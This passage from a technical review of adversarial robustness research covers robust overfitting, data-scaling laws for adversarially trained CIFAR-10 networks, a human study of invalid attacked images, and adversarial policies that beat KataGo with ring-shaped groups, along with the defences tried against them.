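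FONTS is the only case here in which the closest point on the true manifold could be found almost exactly, and that point was nearly always the original image. A purifier that always found it would therefore have undone nearly all the ordinary attacks. But the search used the correct letter and typeface, which a defender would have to work out from the attacked image. An attacker who knew about such a purifier could also look for errors on the manifold, which are harder to find and become rarer as the classifier's test error falls.

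## Whether more training data closes the gap

Adversarial training adds the off-manifold images that clean data lack, but only close to the training images. If networks are vulnerable because their training covers too little, adding more images to adversarial training should keep raising robust accuracy on unseen images. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, expanding the training set from the original 50,000 images to hundreds of millions.

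### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on new images when training goes on too long, which rarely happens with ordinary networks. They called this decline robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, after 100 and 150 passes. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down.

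It happened on every dataset they tried. The table compares the highest robust accuracy reached during training with the robust accuracy at the end, for ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy at peak | Robust accuracy at end | Clean accuracy at peak | Clean accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
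| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On every dataset except ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the drop. Robust overfitting probably also explains part of the 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured, since their network classified all of its attacked training images correctly.

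The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy peaked. Rice and colleagues showed that this matched more elaborate methods developed over several years. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing one method at its peak with another past its peak. For example, TRADES, which adds a penalty when a network's predictions differ between clean and attacked versions of an image, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, apparently a large improvement on plain adversarial training. That figure came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut, and robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its own peak, reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack.

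They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, where early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Penalties on large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images gave final robust accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2%. Wider networks also overfitted but reached higher peaks, so excess capacity does not seem to be the cause. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping, with the best saved network reaching 59.8% when 500,000 images were added. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), adding those images eliminates robust overfitting completely.

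### When robust overfitting occurs

The overfitted network seems to keep what it has learned about the classes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from the peak to the end of training and finds that some lose their robustness even though the network still classifies the clean versions correctly. The paper proposes that the network has learned the robust feature but has also memorised noise in the training images, which an attacker can use to override that feature. Unlike the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues, which also predict labels on new images, memorised noise predicts nothing outside the training set. Robust overfitting is therefore a failure of generalisation in the textbook sense.

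Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, worked out when such memorising does no harm. Their artificial images consist of a few patches. One patch contains a signal $\mu$ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. A simplified vision transformer trains on $N$ of these images until it fits them almost perfectly under attack. If the conditions of the theorem hold, its robust error on new images is at most

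$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and $\tau$ is the attacker's budget for each patch. An attacker with a budget half as long as the signal reduces the exponent to a quarter of its original size. The main condition is that $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be large enough, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many images. Larger budgets make the condition stricter. They also stop the network from learning which patch to attend to, and it then behaves like a linear classifier. Once the budget is large compared with the signal, the guarantee fails.

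This agrees with *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which reports severe robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets and much less at 2/255. However, the theorem assumes that every image contains a clean, robust feature, and supporters of the representation account doubt that real networks find such features so easily.

A different theory concerns the length of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give an upper limit on the difference between training and test loss under attack. As the number of training images grows, the limit approaches

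$$\frac{2L_\theta\,(4\beta\gamma+2L_\theta)}{\psi}\,T$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps and $\gamma$ is the attacker's budget. The other symbols measure how sharply the network's outputs and gradients can change. The limit rises with longer training and larger budgets, as robust overfitting does. But it never falls to zero, however many training images there are, so it can't explain why extra images stop the overfitting. It also stays above zero when $\gamma=0$, which is ordinary training, where this overfitting rarely appears. The limit is probably too loose to identify the cause.

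### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

The 500,000 extra images came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues. They used an ordinary classifier to label unlabelled photographs, then added these to adversarial training. Although the classifier was not robust, the resulting network was much more robust.

Researchers then replaced photographs with generated images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used 100 million of them in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Wang, Pang and colleagues used up to 50 million images from newer diffusion models in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, from the RobustBench list that Croce and colleagues maintain. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width.

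| Training method | Extra images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | None | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

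The networks grew along with the data, so the table overstates the effect of data alone. It is fairer to compare networks of the same design. With a WideResNet-28-10, the three methods that used extra data reached 59.53%, 63.38% and 67.31%. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2020 reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. The gains were 7.8 and 8.7 points respectively, although the methods in the first comparison also differed in other ways.

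The success of generated images complicates the idea that CIFAR-10 contains too little information for robust learning, because it shows that the lack of data is partly a weakness of the training method. Gowal and colleagues trained their generators only on the original 50,000 photographs, so the generated images added no new observations. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved for their Gaussian problem applies to every learning method, including training on generated images. If a bound of that kind had limited CIFAR-10 networks to around 50% robust accuracy, generated images could not have raised them to 66%. Either the photographs held more usable information than plain adversarial training extracted, or the generator's design supplied useful assumptions about what images look like.

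In the May 2026 copy of the RobustBench list, the top CIFAR-10 entry still dates from 2024. It comes from the scaling study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues and has 73.71% robust accuracy. The next entry, a network called MeanSparse, has 73.10%, probably measured with an adaptive attack. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first, using its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget in *VanillaBench* is newer than 2024. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

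### A formula for robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough data and computing power. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images from seven versions of three kinds of generator. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so the results measure the value of a new image.

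They rated each generator by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. An FID of 0 is perfect, and theirs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With $N$ parameters and $D$ images, their fitted formula for the loss simplifies to

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images, and only a better generator can reduce it. A fitted straight line, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, converts the loss $L$ into robust accuracy.

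Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated images, including repeats, from a set of 300 million. It also saw one real photograph for every seven generated images. The formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561 for a network of this size, this number of images and an FID of 1.65. The predicted accuracy is about 74%, and the network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. This match makes the prediction look slightly better than it is, because the straight line describes accuracy under a slightly weaker attack and the formula ignores the real photographs.

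The formula also implied that the previous record holder, the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

With a perfect generator, the last term falls to 0.48 and the predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%. The best network is about 16 points below that ceiling. By a rough calculation from the formula, about 4 of those points are due to the network's limited size, 6 to limited data and 6 to imperfections in the generated images. Ten times as many images would raise its accuracy by only about 2 points.

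Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly 700 million times as many as their best network needed, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. In their recipe, the attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

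The ceiling is less certain than the fit to existing networks. The formula includes a constant that no amount of data can remove, so it was bound to produce some ceiling, and the height of that ceiling depends on an extrapolation over nearly nine powers of ten. An alternative formula that treats image quality differently has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. A simple curve fitted to the best loss at each computing budget implies an accuracy of about 88% at $10^{25}$ operations with one of the better generators, while the two formulas imply 80% and 79%. All three describe one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better design could follow a different curve.

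### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy levels off below 100% because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. The three people then classified the clean versions.

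The people's average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, around 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula.

Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers also applied a stricter rule, under which an image was valid only if at least two of the four participants (including GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the object look like something else, such as a cat like a bird. In the rest, the object had become too unclear to recognise.

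The correct answer to an invalid image has changed, so neither account has to explain why a network gets it "wrong". If the ceiling is 90% rather than 100%, a robust accuracy of 74% leaves 16 points to explain instead of 26. With the 727 invalid images removed, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%, a similar gap of 17 points. Counting only those images as impossible would put the ceiling at 92.7% and leave 19 points.

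These figures are rough. The study had only three human participants, all of them colleagues, and they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so part of the human error came from the difficulty of small, blurry photographs. The attacks also weren't designed to fool people, who might do worse against attacks that were. The match between the formula and the human study is weaker than it looks, because the formula describes an ideal network, whereas the invalid images came from attacks on one particular network. Attacks on another network might produce more or fewer invalid images. A network could also exceed the ceiling by keeping the original label when the picture has clearly changed, which is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

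Invalid images may also help to explain robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looked partly like a dog after a training attack but kept the label "horse". Adversarial training can therefore create its own label noise, and probably more of it at larger budgets. For a smooth network that fits such noise, the theorem of More and colleagues puts the gap between training and test loss at no less than

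$$\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, $\hat R_0$ the clean training loss, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and $\rho$ the budget. If the noise level is 0.10, the training loss is zero and $L\rho$ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. The number of images doesn't appear in this bound, so more data helps only if the network stops fitting the noise. A network that sees each image once has little opportunity to memorise it, which may be one reason why very large sets of generated images work so well.

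### Adversarial training on images from the web

Generated CIFAR-10 images are all small pictures from the same ten classes. Web images are much more varied, so they better test whether coverage is the problem. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained CLIP from the start on the web dataset DataComp-1B, using images altered to make CLIP match them to the wrong captions. Earlier researchers had briefly trained a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet photographs.

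The table compares the new model with an undefended CLIP and with the more robust versions of two earlier models, TeCoA and FARE. Each model classifies photographs by matching them to class names. The attack budget is 4/255. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of familiar objects, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked | ObjectNet, attacked |
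|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 40.7% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 41.9% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training on web images | 74.8% | 60.0% | 81.5% | 42.9% |

The new model was much more robust, and its advantage was larger on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than on ImageNet. We would expect this if the earlier models' training had covered only images close to ImageNet photographs. But the new model was also larger, was adversarially trained for far longer and used better captions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of more data.

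It also does not show a departure from the slow curve that Bartoldson and colleagues found, because their formula applies to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and does not cover models trained on captions. The web-trained model can be compared more loosely with the robust ImageNet classifiers in *VanillaBench*, which score between 26% and 64% at the same budget of 4/255. It falls near the top of that range, which is impressive for a model without specific training on ImageNet's classes but not a breakthrough in robust accuracy.

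Enlarging the dataset without adversarial training does much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. If the trend for data holds over the whole range, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would reduce attack success by only about 14%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. The tests also covered changes in structure and colour, so these figures are not directly comparable with robust accuracy under PGD.

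### Better coverage or better features

The CIFAR-10 results favour the generalisation account in one important respect. When the same network design is trained on more attacked images, robust accuracy on new images rises and robust overfitting disappears. If the network had learned the wrong features for reasons unrelated to data, more training images would not improve it so steadily.

But the extra images in these experiments changed more than coverage, because they were all attacked, and adversarial training penalises fragile features. A network can satisfy that penalty on a small dataset by memorising how to treat each image. Memorising becomes much harder with hundreds of millions of images, so the network has to find features that still work when images it has never seen are attacked. More data would then help by changing the features, as the representation account requires. This explanation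 also fits the small effect of extra data without adversarial training.

The deceptive images in the human study also support this. To fool Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, the attack sometimes had to produce an image that looked like a bird to people too. For those images at least, the network must have been using evidence much closer to what people use.

The slow rate of improvement is harder to attribute to either account. By the fitted formula, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 20 times as many images. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, because in their problem robust error falls to 1% once there are enough examples. Slow improvement is not in itself a sign of the wrong features, since formulas of the same kind describe how ordinary language models improve with data. A supporter of the representation account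 could still say that data are an inefficient way to teach features that a better design would build in. The quality of the generated images matters about as much as their number. This also fits either account, because better images could improve coverage or show the right features more clearly.

Extra data has removed part of the weakness, and label errors account for another part. A curve of accuracy against data cannot show whether the remaining 16 points or so come from poor generalisation or from gaps in learned representations, because accuracy should rise with more data in either case.

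## Whether a defence carries over to attacks it was not trained on

The experiments with extra data tested networks on the same kind of attack they were trained on. Changing the attack tests whether a network has learned the right concept, which should let it resist new versions of the attack, or has memorised how to treat particular cases, which should make it fail on them.

### New distortions of images

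Adversarial training covers a set of perturbations whose shape depends on the norm used to limit them. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the usual ℓ∞ budget sees changes of up to 8/255 to every colour value at once. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can instead change four values by 0.25 each, about eight times as much per value. The network's training never included such large changes to individual values, although it did include perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The set of perturbations used in training contains everything an ℓ2 attacker could try only if the attacker's budget is at most 0.031. It is therefore unsurprising that robustness in one norm need not carry over to others, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report.

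Adversarial training has mixed results on distortions that no attacker chose. Ford and colleagues found that it helped with random noise, and Mouton and colleagues found that it helped with damaged tissue slides, but it made a network much worse on very low-contrast images. Its benefits evidently extend beyond the attack used in training, but not to every distortion. High scores on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking don't show whether a defence carries over, because that ranking uses the norm and budget that most of the networks trained against.

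Photographs also make it hard to test whether a model has learned a concept, because nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a cat. The board game Go is easier to test with, because the rules determine who wins and a person can state the relevant concept in a sentence or two.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones don't move once placed. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe from capture, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

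KataGo is an open-source Go program, far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. The program then looks ahead from the promising moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it does this before each move. It learns mostly from games against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive the output, but it could not read the weights. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming a perfect opponent.

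Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no lookahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that forbade passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

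The new attacker builds a small group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and begins to fill its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as an amateur would easily do, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

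KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computation to train the attacker as had gone into KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it.

People can use the trick as well. *Human games* records that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program available on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs it had never trained on. These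 rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win no games against such opponents.

These positions are adversarial examples in a looser sense than altered photographs. The attacker has no perturbation budget, because any legal move is allowed. The correct answer is also never in doubt, so none of the failures can be due to labels that no longer fit the input.

### Training on constructed positions

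In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to begin from hand-written positions containing such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

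Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. They expected Go to favour the defence because the programs are already far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well. Retraining the attacker nevertheless raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using about 8% of the computation used to train the defended program. The 92% figure probably applies to modest amounts of lookahead, because the attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. That attacker's rings were larger and more oblong than the original ones.

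Another attacker started from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned about rings. It found an unrelated weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would break the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier whole-board position. A group that KataGo had evaluated as dead then survives. The attacker won 91% of games this way at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

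KataGo's network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, so it had the relevant information. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions for these positions didn't change when the superko rule was switched. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters and the gift is harmless. The network seems to have learned to ignore a difference that is nearly always irrelevant, which would be a case of excessive invariance.

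### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had written their training positions by hand, so the positions may have been too few and too similar. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues varied the attacks automatically. They trained KataGo against the current attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. When KataGo was the one training, it played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

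Each new defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Defenders also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because their training data still included those games. So the problem was not that the network forgot one defence while learning the next, although a commenter on the original attack had predicted that it would.

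But the next attacker usually succeeded. Every attacker in the series relied on rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and, above all, the shape of the small group inside it. For human players, these differences are slight and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop.

The researchers then trained new attackers that had played no part in the nine rounds. One of them beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. That 5% is measured against the defender's full 28,296 GPU-days, most of which went into the original KataGo network, which had no special training against rings. The nine rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about 21% of that. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender's search was increased to 4,096 visits.

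The table lists the main results. Each attacker's computation includes what was used to produce its starting network. The last column compares this amount with the total computation used to produce the attacked program.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
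| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
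| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original KataGo lost 72% of games under attack even at ten million visits, while the defended versions lost less often with under a hundredth of that lookahead. But the defences also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games without using an adversarial strategy.

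### A network that sees the whole board

All the programs known to have the weakness used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. This may keep them from correctly recognising a ring that stretches over half the board. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from the whole board. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself, and at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human professionals.

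Like the convolutional networks, the Go-playing transformer misjudged rings of stones, even on an 11 by 11 board. The original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack needed. It compares the attacker's 2,632 GPU-days of training with only 563 for the transformer, but most of the attacker's training had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Retraining the attacker against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. However, the transformer was much less thoroughly trained than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper one might do better. Their result rules out convolution as the whole cause of the weakness, but the design of the network may still matter.

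Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that a network's design matters somewhat. They compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, their estimate of how likely the attack was to succeed fell from 70.44% for the convolutional network to 23.91% for the hybrid. However, these were recorded games from an old attacker, and nobody trained a new one against the hybrid. The same test would have made KataGo's first defence look like a success.

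### Three readings of the failure

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature, the cyclic shape, that amateurs learn easily. This is the missing-feature form of the representation account. The best evidence is that the attacker has to change so little. A network with a working concept of a surrounded ring should not be much affected by whether the group inside has one eye or none. But after thousands of games in which rings decided the result, each defender still could not defend against rings that people can barely tell from the old ones.

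David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed something more specific, in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may have learned a method of counting liberties that is correct for ordinary groups and wrong for rings. In a convolutional network, information travels across the board one step at a time, so a natural method is for each stone to pass a running total to its neighbour. A much simplified version, for stones in a line, is

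$$m_i^{(t+1)} = m_{i-1}^{(t)} + \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties that stone $i$ contributes and $m_i^{(t)}$ is the total it reports after $t$ layers. Take a line of 20 stones with 10 liberties. The first stone has nothing to add to its own count, the total grows along the line, and the last stone reports 10 however many layers follow. Now join the ends. There is no first stone any more, and the total keeps going round. After 40 layers it has passed every stone twice and stands at 20. The network thinks a group in serious danger has liberties to spare.

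A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training does little to favour such a method. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole ring. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may be overcounting eyes rather than liberties. That would explain its confidence better, since a group with several eyes is almost always safe whatever surrounds it.

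Wu tested part of this by editing positions. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports that the large error appears when an added connection closes the loop, but not after other edits, including ones that leave a group surrounded with the loop still open.

These edits are good evidence that the loop itself matters, but they don't show what method the network uses, and Wu says the explanation is not proven. The transformer also fails, so step-by-step counting in a convolutional network can't be the only cause of the error.

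The remaining explanation, the generalisation account, is that the weakness comes from the training games. Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely factor, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits has little incentive to explore strange positions. Wu argues similarly in a later comment under *Beyond the Board* that ordinary games cover fights between large groups fairly well, but that too little of what the network learns from those fights carries over to rings, which are rare.

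Self-play is not necessary for the weakness. Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large rings seldom occur in human games either, so their rarity could still be the cause.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the weakness in KataGo's activations. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate maps of the board within a layer) differed sharply. They then gave the ring position to a version of KataGo that had trained on constructed positions. Its activations in those channels had shifted in much the same way as when the ring was broken.

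So the network reacts to the difference between a ring and a broken ring, which is some evidence against the claim that it has no representation of the shape. But the reaction may only reflect a miscount. If the network overcounts liberties in a ring and counts correctly once the ring is broken, some channels must differ, even if none of them represents a ring. The shift after training would then mean that the count had become more accurate for this position. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the channels directly and checking whether KataGo's judgement of many different rings improved.

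### KataGo since 2024

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that after training on many more constructed positions, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the rings it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, liberties, eyes and the number of groups involved, and any set of examples will miss some combinations. The network seems to need examples of nearly every combination, whereas people usually understand the idea after a few.

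KataGo has also begun using transformers, a change of architecture. Its release notes of May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental training of these networks. A company that sells Go analysis has since adopted the finished versions and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights (AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*). Neither announcement mentions a test against ring attacks, and greater strength in ordinary play did not protect against them before. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic way, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), but he was not reporting a test of any particular version.

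### Fixed attackers and fresh ones

The gap between old and newly trained attackers also appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a defence in the video game StarCraft II collapsed when the attackers were retrained and their number changed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of 432 settings of one attack method against six defences for learning agents. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another, so a defence can look strong only because nobody tuned the attacker to it.

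Both accounts can explain why a defence stops a fixed attacker from winning easily but fails against a new one. On the generalisation account, the defender's new games cover the region where the old attacker operates, and the next attacker moves outside it. On the representation account, the network learns to recognise the surface details of one kind of ring without learning why rings are dangerous, and the next attacker changes those details.

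The hand-written rule about passing, by contrast, was effective against a new attacker. Wang and colleagues trained the later attacker from the start against a program with that rule, and checked that none of its wins came from early passing. The rule defines a safe pass in general terms, so the attacker had no variant left to find. A network that had learned an equally general rule about rings should force attackers to look for a different weakness, but no defended version of KataGo has done this.

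Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of attacks. They note that finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so methods that need less computation, such as latent adversarial training (which perturbs a network's internal activations), might help. But if training on a much larger collection of rings stopped new attackers, the network could have either learned the concept or merely seen nearly every case.

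A better experiment would change the input features but not the training games. KataGo already receives hand-made inputs, such as a map of stones that a standard capturing sequence can take. Researchers could add the correct number of liberties for every group and a mark for stones that belong to a large ring, then train on ordinary games without constructed positions. If new attackers could no longer win with rings, the missing features would have been the main fault. If they still won, and only adding games with rings to the training data helped, the fault would be mostly in the data.

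The gift attack is a reason to doubt that the extra inputs alone would be enough. In that attack, the network already had the relevant input but had not learned to use it, because it so rarely made a difference. A companion experiment could therefore keep the number of ring positions fixed and vary only how many kinds they include. For example, two networks, one with the extra inputs and one without, could train on the same games with rings around one-eyed groups, then each face a new attacker restricted to rings around groups with no eyes. If only the network with the extra inputs resisted, the difference would have to come from the representation.

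## Whether the weakness is in the features or in the classifier built on them

Nobody has run that experiment on a Go program, but researchers have run a similar one on image networks. They split a network into a representation $g$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier $h$, which turns the features into a label. Then they freeze $g$, train a new $h$ and measure robust accuracy. If the weakness is in the features, ordinary features should stay fragile under any classifier, and robust features should stay robust even under a classifier trained without adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues built a car detector on frozen features, but it couldn't show whether the weakness was in the features because they had no robust features to compare it with.

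### A limit that no classifier can exceed

Some features rule out robustness whichever classifier uses them, as Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, proved. They define the vulnerability of a representation as the most information an attacker can remove from it:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\big[I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\big]$$

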